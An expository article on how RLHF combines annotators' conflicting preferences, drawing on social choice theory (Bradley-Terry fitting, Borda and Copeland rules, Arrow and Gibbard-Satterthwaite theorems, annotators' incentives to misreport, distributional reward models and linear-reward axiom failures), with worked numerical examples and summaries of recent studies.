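# Learning one AI policy from people who disagree: preference aggregation, welfare and strategic reporting in RLHF

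## How models learn from human comparisons, and what voting theory adds

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its outputs. Developers use it mostly on language models, after the model has first learned to predict large amounts of text. They ask people to compare pairs of the model's answers, fit a statistical model to the comparisons, and adjust the language model to produce more of the kind of answer people chose. The method suits qualities such as helpfulness or tact, which are far easier to recognise than to define.

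When the people making the comparisons want different things, training also settles their disagreement, whether or not the developers meant it to. Researchers in social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine a group's preferences into one decision, have worked on this problem since the eighteenth century, mostly with elections in mind. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys recent attempts to apply the theory to RLHF.

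### From comparisons to a policy

Training starts from a base policy, $\pi_{\text{base}}$. A policy is the model seen as a rule that gives each prompt $x$ a probability distribution over responses $y$. An annotator compares two responses to a prompt and picks the better one. Each choice is stored as a triple $(x, y^+, y^-)$, where $y^+$ is the chosen response and $y^-$ is the other. Standard pipelines do not use the annotator's identity.

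Developers then fit a reward model, a function $r(x,y)$ that gives each response a numerical score. To get from choices to scores they need an assumption about how people choose, and nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(y \succ y') = \sigma\big(\eta\,[r(x,y) - r(x,y')]\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

The left side is the chance that an annotator prefers $y$ to $y'$. The choice precision $\eta$ measures how reliably people pick the response with the higher reward. With $\eta = 1$, a reward gap of 1 gives a 73% chance of picking the better response, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. With $\eta = 5$, a gap of 1 gives more than 99%. The formula depends only on the difference in rewards, so adding a constant to every reward has no observable effect.

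Fitting means choosing the reward model's parameters $\theta$ to minimise a loss over the dataset, here with $\eta = 1$:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_{(x,y^+,y^-)} \log\Big(1 + \exp\big(-[r_\theta(x,y^+) - r_\theta(x,y^-)]\big)\Big).$$

A comparison adds about 0.05 to the loss if the reward model scores the chosen response 3 points above the rejected one, and about 3.05 if the chosen response scores 3 points lower. Minimising the total loss over all comparisons finds the rewards under which the observed choices were most likely.

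Finally, developers train the policy to earn high reward without moving too far from where it began:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)] - \beta^{-1}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and a larger $\beta$ weakens the penalty for moving away from the base policy. If training reaches the exact optimum, the new policy is $\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\exp(\beta\, r(x,y))$. If the base policy produces two responses equally often and their rewards differ by 0.5, the higher-reward response gets 62% of their combined probability at $\beta = 1$ and more than 99% at $\beta = 10$. Halpern and colleagues point out that a small error in how the reward model combined people's preferences can therefore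 become a large error in the policy's output.

Most of the proofs in this area use a simpler reward model, the linear reward:

$$r_\theta(x,y) = \langle \theta, \varphi(x,y)\rangle.$$

Here $\varphi(x,y)$ is a list of $d$ numbers that describes the response, for instance the internal representation left after removing a language model's last layer, and $\theta$ is a list of $d$ weights. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) gives every annotator $i$ a separate vector $\theta_i$ to represent disagreement. Suppose the only two features were brevity and warmth. An annotator with $\theta = (2,1)$ gives a response with features $(0.5, 1)$ a reward of 2 and a response with features $(1, 0.2)$ a reward of 2.2, so she prefers the second. An annotator with $\theta = (1,3)$ gives them 3.5 and 1.6, so he prefers the first. The linear model is a convenient simplification, since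 real features have no such readable names and developers often train $\varphi$ along with $\theta$. Under this model, $d$ numbers per person determine that person's preferences over every response, including responses nobody has compared.

### How much annotators disagree

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025, for the AAAI-26 conference) gives some evidence that annotators differ for reasons other than slips of attention. If slips were the only cause, one reward function would describe all annotators, and more data would average out the noise. The researchers recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. The prompts all concerned gender. The responses came from a small model without safety filtering, which the researchers sometimes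 instructed to answer as, for example, a believer in patriarchy or an empathetic person. Each annotator rated five responses on five scales (toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness), giving 27,375 ratings of 1,761 prompt-response pairs, with about three annotators per pair.

Annotators gave differing ratings to the same response in 85.3% of cases. That sounds like a lot, but the bar is low: "agree" against "strongly agree" counts as a disagreement, and the researchers had picked provocative material. Their regression is more informative, since it compares demographic groups while holding the other characteristics fixed. These are the statistically significant differences:

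| Comparison | Scale | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Men against women | Toxicity | 0.82 |
| Men against women | Stereotypical bias | 0.79 |
| Conservatives against liberals | Sensitivity | 1.28 |
| Conservatives against liberals | Emotional awareness | 1.27 |
| Black against White annotators | Sensitivity | 1.58 |
| Black against White annotators | Emotional awareness | 1.44 |
| Ages 51–60 against 18–30 | Helpfulness | 0.59 |

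The study's abstract describes the first row as men rating responses "18% less toxic", which is easy to misread. An odds ratio of 0.82 means men's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were 18% lower. For example, if half the women called a response toxic, about 45% of the men would. The researchers estimated seventy such coefficients, so chance alone would produce three or four significant ones, but most of these seven have p-values too small for chance to be a likely explanation. Americans and Germans did not differ significantly on any scale.

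Demographics also explain less of the disagreement than one might expect, because people in the same group agreed only weakly about toxicity. Within each group, Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.33 and 0.44. A method that gives "women" or "conservatives" a single reward function would still average over people who disagree.

Ali and colleagues then trained seven open models on different subsets of the ratings, using direct preference optimisation, which fits the policy to comparisons without a separate reward model. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the results. Models trained on women's ratings were 0.035 less toxic, on a scale from 0 to 1, than models trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White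 raters' feedback scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black raters'. These differences are small and reflect GPT-4o-mini's standard, so a lower score does not mean that the model served the people who gave the feedback any worse.

How the researchers handled disagreement about the same response made a larger difference. They built five versions of the toxicity data and measured how much training on each reduced toxicity compared with the untrained models.

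| Treatment of conflicting ratings | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| One annotator's rating | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous cases | −0.039 |

Part of this is surely due to the amount of data. With disagreement in about 85% of cases, the unanimous set can hold only about 260 of the 1,761 pairs, while keeping every rating gives over 5,000 labels. But averaging leaves one label per pair, as majority voting does, and its results were still close to those from the full data. This suggests that the minority ratings contained something useful for training, perhaps just their intensity, that majority voting discarded. Toxicity is a narrow measure, though, and dissenting annotators would not necessarily have chosen the less toxic model.

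### What it could mean to respect disagreement

People often mean different things by "pluralistic" AI, and *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three. Asked whether it is wrong to eat meat, an Overton-pluralistic model gives all the reasonable answers in one response. (In politics, the Overton window is the range of views that the public finds acceptable.) Someone has to decide which answers are reasonable, and a poor choice produces false balance. A steerable model answers faithfully from whatever perspective the user specifies, such as Buddhist or utilitarian, but risks reducing a tradition to a stereotype. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a reference population does, so if 30% of the population say yes, the model answers yes 30% of the time. It would also repeat harmful views as often as people in that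 population hold them.

A model can match a population's overall opinions while misrepresenting the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give an example with two equal-sized groups, in which 80% of one group and 20% of the other choose option A. A model that swaps the two groups' opinions still matches the overall 50–50 split.

Most of the theory in this field has a different aim, which is to choose a single collective policy for people who disagree about what it should do, much as a legislature passes one law for everybody. Sometimes such a choice is unavoidable. A model that millions of people share needs default behaviour, and it either answers a certain kind of dangerous question or refuses. A collective policy may randomise, and its output may then look a lot like distributional pluralism. But a collective policy is judged by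 how good it is for people by their own standards, and it can score well on that without resembling their opinions.

### Three ways to add people up

"Good for people" needs a definition once one person's gain is another's loss. Let $u_i(\pi)$ be annotator $i$'s utility from policy $\pi$, which in RLHF usually means the average reward of its responses according to that annotator's own preferences. A social welfare function combines everyone's utilities into one number. Utilitarian welfare is the sum or average, egalitarian welfare is the minimum, and Nash welfare is the product. With two annotators and three candidate policies, the three can all disagree:

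| Policy | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Sum | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 12 | 1 | **13** | 1 | 12 |
| Q | 8 | 3 | 11 | 3 | **24** |
| R | 4 | 4 | 8 | **4** | 16 |

The utilitarian rule picks P, which leaves annotator 2 with almost nothing. The egalitarian rule picks R, which raises the lowest utility from 3 to 4 but gives up a good deal of total utility. The Nash product is highest at Q because it responds to proportional changes. Going from Q to P raises annotator 1's utility by half but cuts annotator 2's by two thirds.

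All three rules need numbers that people's comparisons don't directly provide. Multiplying annotator 2's utilities by ten, as if that person used a bigger scale, flips the utilitarian choice from P to R and the egalitarian choice from R to P. Nash welfare still picks Q, because rescaling one person's utilities multiplies every product by the same factor. However, Nash welfare depends on where zero is set. Adding ten to each of annotator 2's utilities changes its choice to P but leaves the utilitarian ranking unchanged. Anyone who maximises welfare from feedback therefore has to assume a scale or a zero point.

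Collecting only one comparison from each annotator also limits what can be learned. Suppose half of all annotators choose one response and half the other. Everyone might be indifferent, or there might be two camps that strongly dislike each other's choice. Halpern and colleagues report that, for linear rewards, one comparison per annotator is not enough to distinguish these cases, which rules out any objective that depends on the difference. Under mild conditions, two comparisons per annotator are enough.

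### Rankings, cycles and Arrow's theorem

Classical voting theory avoids the problem of scales by using only rankings. Suppose three annotators rank four responses to the same prompt:

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mara | A | D | B | C |
| Nils | B | C | A | D |
| Petra | C | A | B | D |

Mara and Petra prefer A to B. Mara and Nils prefer B to C. Nils and Petra prefer C to A. The majority therefore goes round in a circle, although each annotator is perfectly consistent. This is a Condorcet cycle, and whichever response one picks, a majority would rather have another. A single list of rewards cannot represent a cycle, because numbers always line up in an order. (Some methods respond by choosing a lottery over responses, called a maximal lottery, in place of a single winner.)

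The Borda count always produces an ordering. It scores each response by how often annotators prefer it to another response, averaged over the alternatives. Here, three annotators each compare every response with the three others, so each response appears in nine comparisons. A wins six, B and C win five each, and D wins two, so A comes first. In an idealised setting, RLHF that pools everyone's comparisons ranks responses in the same order as the Borda count.

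Suppose Mara moves D to the bottom of her ranking and Nils moves D up to second place. Everyone still ranks A, B and C in the same order. But B now wins six comparisons and A wins five, so moving D, a response that was never going to win, has changed the winner from A to B.

Kenneth Arrow's theorem of 1951 concerns rules that turn a finite group's rankings of three or more options into one collective ranking, which must itself be complete and free of cycles. No such rule can meet all four of these conditions, which appear in much the same form in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem*:

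- Unrestricted domain: the rule works for every combination of coherent individual rankings.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective order of two options depends only on how individuals order those two.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no one person whose strict preferences the collective ranking always follows.

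The Borda count fails the independence condition, as D's move showed. The intuition behind the theorem is that independence requires the rule to decide each pair of options without regard to the others, so the separate results can form a cycle. They are guaranteed to be consistent only if they all come from one person's ranking, which makes that person a dictator.

### When people gain by misreporting

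Arrow's theorem takes the rankings as given, but Petra has a reason to misreport hers. After D's move, B wins if everyone reports honestly, and Petra ranks B third. If she reports A, C, D, B instead of her true order C, A, B, D, then A wins six comparisons and B wins five, so she gets her second choice.

A method is strategyproof if nobody can ever profit in this way. Let $f$ be the method, which maps everyone's reports to a policy. Write $\theta_i$ for annotator $i$'s true preferences, $\hat\theta_i$ for any other report they might make, and $\hat\theta_{-i}$ for the reports of everybody else. Strategyproofness requires that

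$$u_i\big(f(\theta_i, \hat\theta_{-i})\big) \;\ge\; u_i\big(f(\hat\theta_i, \hat\theta_{-i})\big)$$

for every annotator, all true preferences, every false report and whatever the others do. In RLHF nobody hands in a vector. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) models a strategic annotator as someone who answers comparisons as if they had a different $\theta$.

A method is approximately strategyproof, or $\varepsilon$-strategyproof, if no misreport raises an annotator's utility by more than $\varepsilon$. Whether a given $\varepsilon$ is small depends on the range of rewards. A gain of 0.01 is small if rewards run from 0 to 1, but it is half the range if they run from 0 to 0.02. Guarantees for RLHF tend to be approximate because the method learns from a finite number of noisy comparisons. Its estimates are slightly off even when annotators are honest, and a misreport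 could happen to shift them in the annotator's favor.

Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved that a strategyproof voting rule must be a dictatorship if it is deterministic, picks a single winner, accepts any rankings people submit, and allows at least three options to win. With only two options, majority voting is strategyproof, since voting for the option one likes less can only help that option. A third option creates the opportunity that Petra used, because a person can then rank a favourite or a rival insincerely low to influence which of the other options wins. Gibbard's 1973 result covers any form of input, including grades and scores, so asking annotators for more detailed feedback does not by itself solve the problem.

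Randomization helps a little. In 1977 Gibbard studied rules that turn rankings into a probability distribution over options, again with every strict ranking allowed. Such a rule is strategyproof if no misreport can raise a person's expected utility, whatever utilities underlie their ranking. He proved that every strategyproof rule is a lottery over rules of two types. In one, a single person's ballot determines the result, and in the other, only two options can ever win. Neither type gives anyone a reason to lie, because a person either decides alone or faces a two-way choice. If several people's ballots instead jointly shape a choice among three or more options, someone can sometimes gain by lying. When there are at least three options and an option that everyone ranks first must win for certain, the only strategyproof rules are random dictatorships, which draw one person with probabilities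 fixed in advance and choose that person's favourite.

These theorems depend heavily on the assumption that people can hold any ranking. Suppose responses differ only in length, and each annotator has an ideal length and likes a response less the further it is from that ideal. Then choosing the median of the ideals is strategyproof and not dictatorial. An annotator whose ideal is shorter than the median can move the median only by claiming an ideal longer than it, which moves the median further from what they want. Linear rewards also exclude some rankings. If the features of response B lie exactly halfway between those of A and C, then B's reward is the average of the other two, and no annotator can rank B strictly first. The impossibility theorems therefore do not automatically carry over to RLHF, and each setting needs its own proof that the impossibility does or does not hold.

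### Where RLHF is unlike an election

An election has a short list of candidates, and every voter can have an opinion on all of them. Dai and Fleisig describe how RLHF differs. Its options are all possible pairs of a prompt and a response, which form an infinite but structured set. Each annotator compares a tiny sample of them, often from prompts the developers picked by hand, and only a few annotators see any given response. The annotators may not be representative of the people who will use the model. RLHF also has to produce a function that scores responses nobody has judged.

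Conditions from classical voting theory need rewriting to apply to reward models. In an election, unanimity means that if every voter prefers $a$ to $b$, the rule ranks $a$ above $b$. In Dai and Fleisig's version, if every person in the population, including those who gave no feedback, would score $a$ above $b$ by more than some margin, then the learned function must do so as well, even when $a$ and $b$ never appeared in training. This condition requires generalisation as much as fairness. Halpern and colleagues add a complication that elections lack. People interact only with the policy optimised against the reward model, and a reward model with good properties can still produce a policy without them.

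Arrow's theorem does not prove that public input into AI systems is hopeless. Dai and Fleisig call that reading naive, because which of the theorem's conditions are worth having depends on the decision being made.

They also consider strategic reporting less pressing when there are so many options and the output is a scoring function. They cite a study of classification in which about 10% of the evaluators had to act together to shift the learned model substantially. That gives some reassurance about a lone annotator in a large crowd, but it comes from a different task, and it gives none about an organised group. Sparse data also increases the influence of a single annotator. With three annotators per response, as in the study by Ali and colleagues, one false rating is a third of the direct evidence about that response, and under a linear reward it shifts the same weights used to score responses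 to every other prompt. Whether annotators should count as voters at all is a separate dispute.

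## Standard RLHF: one reward model for everyone

Pooled RLHF fits a single reward model to everyone's comparisons without recording who made them. Developers who do this are unknowingly using a voting rule. If the reward model can give each response any score, it ranks responses by Borda count.

### Why the fitted rewards follow the Borda count

Take one prompt with a finite list of responses. Suppose annotators have compared every pair equally often, and so many times that sampling error no longer matters. Write $P(y \succ z)$ for the share of comparisons between $y$ and $z$ that $y$ won, so that $P(y \succ z) + P(z \succ y) = 1$. With $\eta = 1$, the Bradley-Terry loss is

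$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\sum_{y \neq z} P(y \succ z)\,\log \sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big).$$

First, change the reward of one response $y$ and hold the others fixed. Two terms involve the pair $y$ and $z$, one for the comparisons $y$ won and one for those it lost. Their combined derivative is

$$-P(y \succ z)\big[1 - \sigma(r(y)-r(z))\big] + P(z \succ y)\,\sigma(r(y)-r(z)) = \sigma(r(y)-r(z)) - P(y \succ z).$$

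Second, at the best-fitting rewards $r^*$ these derivatives must sum to zero for every response:

$$\sum_{z \neq y} \sigma\big(r^*(y) - r^*(z)\big) = \sum_{z \neq y} P(y \succ z).$$

The left side is the number of wins the fitted model predicts for $y$, and the right side is $y$'s Borda count. The model can be wrong about any single pair, but its predicted total for each response must equal that response's Borda count.

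Third, we add ½ to both sides, which counts $y$ as tying with itself. The left side becomes $f(r^*(y))$, where $f(t) = \sum_z \sigma(t - r^*(z))$ and the sum now runs over all responses. This $f$ is the same for every response and increases with $t$. One response therefore has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda count.

The loss does not always have a minimum at finite rewards. If everyone prefers $y$ to everything else, raising its reward always lowers the loss. Theorists usually add a penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_y r(y)^2$, which adds $\lambda t$ to $f$, and the argument still holds.

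The result is much older than RLHF. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation in the second step to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on the problem. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, and Ford did so later, but all of them assumed that a Bradley-Terry model had generated the data. Anderson and colleagues stated the theorem in 2009 in nearly the form given here, where the shares can come from any mixture of people. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) applied it to RLHF.

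If developers depart from the assumption of equally frequent comparisons by showing some responses more often, wins against those responses count for more, so whoever chooses the comparisons influences the ranking. The optimal policy multiplies each response's base probability by $\exp(\beta r)$, so the responses with the highest Borda counts gain the most proportionally. These tend to be responses that few people rank low. Critics of the Borda count complain that this favours bland options over ones that some people love and others hate.

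### Seven annotators and one lie

Suppose five annotators rank four responses in the order A, B, C, D, and two rank them B, C, D, A. Each annotator's ranking gives a response one point for every response below it, so first place earns 3 points, second 2, third 1 and last 0.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points from the five | 15 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Points from the two | 0 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
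| Total | 15 | **16** | 9 | 2 |
| Fitted reward, with A set to 0 | 0 | **0.20** | −1.12 | −2.70 |
| Total after one of the five misreports | **15** | 14 | 10 | 3 |

B wins 16 to 15, although five of the seven put A first. The fitted model predicts that annotators prefer B to A 55% of the time, but 71% prefer A. It gets this pair wrong because B beats C and D every time, and a single list of rewards must also fit those wins. Training would amplify this error. If the base policy produces A and B equally often, B ends up with about 88% of their combined probability at $\beta = 10$.

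One of the five can get the result she prefers by reporting the ranking A, C, D, B. B then falls to 14 points and A wins with 15. She can still answer truthfully about A versus B and lie only when comparing B with C or D, so checking the answers to the disputed comparison would not detect the lie.

The lie improves the outcome by one natural standard, since it restores the response that most annotators rank first and that beats every rival head to head. Its effect on total utility depends on how strongly people feel. If the five annotators get utility 1 from A and 0 from B, and the other two get the reverse, the lie raises the total from 2 to 5. If the five instead get 0.9 from B, the lie lowers the total from 6.5 to 5. Manipulation makes the result depend on who is willing to lie and knows how, but it need not lower every measure of welfare.

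Siththaranjan and colleagues concluded that, in general, annotators can have an incentive to misreport, since voting theorists had long known this about the Borda count. However, pooled RLHF is strategyproof in one special setting with deterministic labels, meaning that annotators gain nothing by lying, as the section on random dictatorship explains.

### Taking the majority vote first

Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent deployments reduce the labels on each pair to a majority vote before fitting the reward model. Every share $P(y \succ z)$ then becomes 0 or 1, and the sum in the proof is the number of head-to-head contests $y$ wins. Ranking by this number is called the Copeland rule. In the example, A wins three contests, B two, C one and D none, so A comes first even when everyone labels honestly.

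Copeland is still open to manipulation in other cases. With ties broken by a fixed order, it is a non-dictatorial voting rule, so the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem applies. Copeland also needs several annotators per pair, because with only one, the majority label is just that annotator's label.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, among voting rules that award points by rank, only the Borda count (or a rescaling of it) can be computed from pooled pairwise comparisons. A rule that counts first choices, for example, cannot. Suppose two annotators rank three responses B, A, C and C, A, B. If they instead ranked them A, B, C and C, B, A, the pooled data would be identical, because the annotators would still split evenly on every pair. But A is someone's first choice only in the second case.

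### Hidden context

Disagreement between people is one case of what Siththaranjan and colleagues call "hidden context", anything that affects an annotator's choice but is not an input to the reward model. It might be who the annotator is, which labelling instructions they received, what day it was, or a lapse of attention.

Their main example is an assistant that helps high-school students with college admissions. The company trains it on customers' feedback, and most customers come from high-income families. When the company asks customers whether they want to hear about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, most prefer other content, so the assistant learns to mention the grant less. Suppose the information lowers utility by 0.1 for 80% of users and raises it by 10 for the other 20%. Including it raises average utility by 1.92, but 80% of comparisons favour the other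 content.

A formula from the same paper shows where the gain goes. Write $u(y,z)$ for the utility of response $y$ in hidden context $z$, and $F_z$ for the function that turns a utility into a percentile among all the responses in that context. Counting a response as tied with itself and averaging over the list,

$$\text{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_z\big[F_z(u(y,z))\big].$$

The Borda count is thus a response's average percentile in people's rankings, so a person's favourite response counts the same whether it would change their life or is only slightly better than the others.

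Sometimes this does no harm. If hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to every response, independently, then under mild conditions the Borda count and average utility give the same order. It would be natural to guess that they also agree whenever the majority sides with average utility on every pair, but that is false:

| Response | Utility | Average utility | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
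| X | 10 for 60% of people, 0 for the rest | **6** | 0.57 |
| Y | 3 for 90% of people, 1 for the rest | 2.8 | **0.60** |
| Z | 2 for everyone | 2 | 0.33 |

Here X beats both Y and Z with 60% of the vote, and Y beats Z with 90%. (The 10% who get 1 from Y all belong to the 40% who get nothing from X.) In each pair, the majority prefers the option with the higher average utility. But pooled RLHF ranks Y first, because Y's wide margin over Z adds more to its total than X's two narrower margins add to X's.

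A better fitting method cannot fully fix this, because comparisons do not reveal average utility. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) proves this for annotators who follow the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose that in one population, everyone values response $b$ at 0.69 more than $a$. In another, half value $b$ at 6.9 more than $a$ and half value it at 0.69 less. Both populations choose $b$ two thirds of the time, but its average advantage is 0.69 in the first and 3.1 in the second, and the paper's construction can make this difference arbitrarily large. The section on Nash learning covers the distortion of pooled RLHF, which is how much average utility it can lose in the worst case.

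Average utility is not obviously the right goal, though. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that serving whichever group has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. The percentile formula protects against fanatics because it ignores how strongly people hold their preferences, which is also why it fails the low-income students.

### Learning a spread of scores

If a single score hides disagreement, one could train the reward model to report how much disagreement there is. Siththaranjan and colleagues call this distributional preference learning. The reward model gives each response a probability distribution over scores. In one version the distribution is a normal curve with mean $\mu(y)$ and standard deviation $s(y)$, and the predicted chance that $y$ beats $z$ is

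$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu(y) - \mu(z)}{\sqrt{s(y)^2 + s(z)^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Training minimises the negative logarithm of this chance over the observed choices. If the means differ by 1 and both standard deviations are 0.5, $y$ wins 92% of the time. If both are 2, it wins 64%. The model can therefore detect disputed responses because their results are closer to even than their average scores would suggest. A second, categorical version gives each response a probability for each of ten evenly spaced scores.

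The formula treats the two scores as independent draws, but one person's opinions of two responses are usually correlated. The spread is therefore better treated as a warning sign than as a measurement of how opinions divide.

For a whole dataset, the researchers compute

$$r^2 = \frac{\operatorname{Var}[\mu(y)]}{\operatorname{Var}[\mu(y)] + \mathbb{E}[s(y)^2]},$$

the fraction of the variation in scores that the responses themselves explain. The rest comes from hidden context.

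They first tried the method on an artificial problem in which responses were numbers between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, a response's utility was its number $a$. From 0.8 up, a hidden coin flip made the utility either $2a$ or 0, so the average was still $a$ and the response at 1 was best on average. An ordinary reward model followed the Borda count rather than average utility. By the percentile formula, a response just under 0.8 scores about 0.9, while the response at 1 scores 0.55. The distributional models correctly gave wide distributions to the responses above 0.8.

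The larger experiment used HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which annotators judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. When the halves are combined, the standard used for each comparison becomes hidden context. The original data had little hidden context because the harmlessness half mostly contained prompts meant to provoke bad behaviour, so a reward model could predict the standard from the prompt. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5, a language model, relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard. When it used the original standard, GPT-3.5 agreed with the human labels 63% of the time. The experiment therefore tests whether the method finds a conflict that the researchers deliberately strengthened with machine-generated labels.

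It detected the conflict. In both versions, $r^2$ was lower on the combined helpfulness and harmlessness labels than on either set alone. The normal-curve version gave 0.89 on helpfulness, 0.77 on harmlessness and 0.53 on the combination. The categorical version gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41, in the same order.

The researchers then tested the reward models on 187 jailbreaks, prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. Each prompt had one safe and one harmful response, and they counted how often each reward model preferred the harmful one. They also measured how often each model agreed with annotators about helpfulness on ordinary prompts.

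| Reward model | Training labels | Prefers harmful response | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Combined | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal curve, mean score | Combined | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal curve, cautious score | Combined | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, mean score | Combined | 32.1% | 66.2% |
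| Categorical, cautious score | Combined | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious score is the first percentile of a response's distribution, so it penalises responses that some annotators might strongly dislike. The distributional models did slightly worse than the standard model without this score. When the categorical model used it, harmful choices fell substantially, to about 25 out of 187 compared with the standard model's 47. The normal-curve model made 38, and that improvement could easily be chance. The experiment tested only the reward models and did not train a chatbot against them.

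A developer who knows that people disagree must still decide whose side to take. This kind of caution works for jailbreaks, where the objectors ought to win. But the Pell Grant information, which most users mildly dislike and a few badly need, also has a wide spread of scores, so a cautious score would push it down further.

### When everyone agrees and the model does not

The Borda theorem assumes that each response's reward can be set independently. Real reward models compute all rewards from shared parameters so that they can score responses nobody has judged. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that the best-fitting linear reward can then rank response B above response A even when every annotator prefers A.

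A small example in the style of their proof has three annotators. Each compares every pair of responses and always chooses the one with the higher reward. Two have the preference vector $\theta = (1, 1)$ and one has $\theta = (-1, 0)$.

| Response | Features | Reward for the two | Reward for the one | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (5, 1) | 6 | −5 | 0.9 |
| B | (3, 1) | 4 | −3 | 0.5 |
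| C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C′ | (−0.001, 0.002) | 0.001 | 0.001 | −0.0002 |

All three prefer C′ to C, but the fitted model scores C higher. The best-fitting vector is about $(0.18, 0)$. Its first weight is positive because the first feature separates A, B and C in the order the majority ranks them. C′ has slightly less of that feature. The second feature would make up for this, but the fit gives it almost no weight. Ranking C and C′ correctly would barely reduce the loss, because they are nearly identical, and it would worsen the fit on the other comparisons.

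Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, attribute the failure to a limit on the length of $\theta$. If the annotators agreed about everything, one could multiply $\theta$ by a large number and fit every comparison almost perfectly. When they disagree about A and B, a large gap between the two rewards fits some of their comparisons badly whichever response gets the higher reward, so the loss keeps $\theta$ small. Because its length is limited, $\theta$ is fitted mainly to the comparisons that affect the loss most, which are the common ones and those between very different responses.

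The result extends beyond the Bradley-Terry model. Ge and colleagues proved it for every loss that is strictly convex, or weakly convex and nondecreasing, provided that the loss is lower at some argument than at zero. These include the exponential and hinge losses common in machine learning. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) points out that the original proof contains a wrong value of $\theta$, which can be corrected without losing the theorem. The same losses also fail pairwise majority consistency, which requires a rule to return the majority's ranking whenever the majority's preferences form a ranking without cycles and some linear reward can produce it. In the example, the two annotators' ranking A, B, C′, C meets these conditions, but the fit does not return it.

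Nasipuri and colleagues measured how often this happens with real opinions. In their dataset, groups of five people each ranked four AI-written statements on a topic under discussion. They sampled 500 groups at a time, represented each statement by 768 features and fitted a linear Bradley-Terry reward. The fitted reward reversed 2.2% of the unanimous preferences and 22.7% of the other majority preferences. Some of the majority reversals are to be expected even with unrestricted rewards, because the Borda count can go against a majority, but this doesn't explain the unanimous ones, since the Borda count always respects a unanimous preference.

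Their alternative is a linear program, an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. It fits $\theta$ to rank every unanimous pair correctly, along with as many majority pairs as cycles allow. Each response may receive an individual correction, and the program penalises both the corrections and the pairs that $\theta$ gets wrong without them. They then discard the corrections, which would be useless for new responses, and keep $\theta$. This reduced reversals to 0.4% and 1.7%, but they counted reversals on the comparisons used for fitting, so the figures do not show that the method ranks unseen responses better.

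### Leximax Copeland

Copeland respects majorities, which suggests taking majority votes first and then fitting a linear reward. Ge and colleagues showed that this guarantees majority consistency but not unanimity. In fact, no rule can always respect unanimity if it uses only the winner of each pair and returns a ranking that a linear reward can produce. Such a rule treats a 51% majority the same as a unanimous one, so when no linear reward can satisfy all the majorities at once, it may overrule the unanimous one.

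Their own rule, leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, uses both kinds of information. It works as follows.

1. Keep only the parameter vectors that rank every unanimous pair correctly.
2. Compute each response's Copeland score.
3. Give first place to the highest-scoring response that some remaining vector ranks first.
4. Give second place to the highest-scoring response that can come second, given the choice of first, and continue down the list.

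The rule satisfies unanimity and majority consistency. If more than half of the annotators share a first choice, that response comes first. If the winning response moves up in an annotator's ranking, it still wins. For the seven annotators above, the Copeland ranking is A, B, C, D, the same as the five annotators' ranking, so the rule returns it as long as a linear reward can represent each annotator's preferences. The rule requires solving small linear programs, and their number grows with the square of the number of responses.

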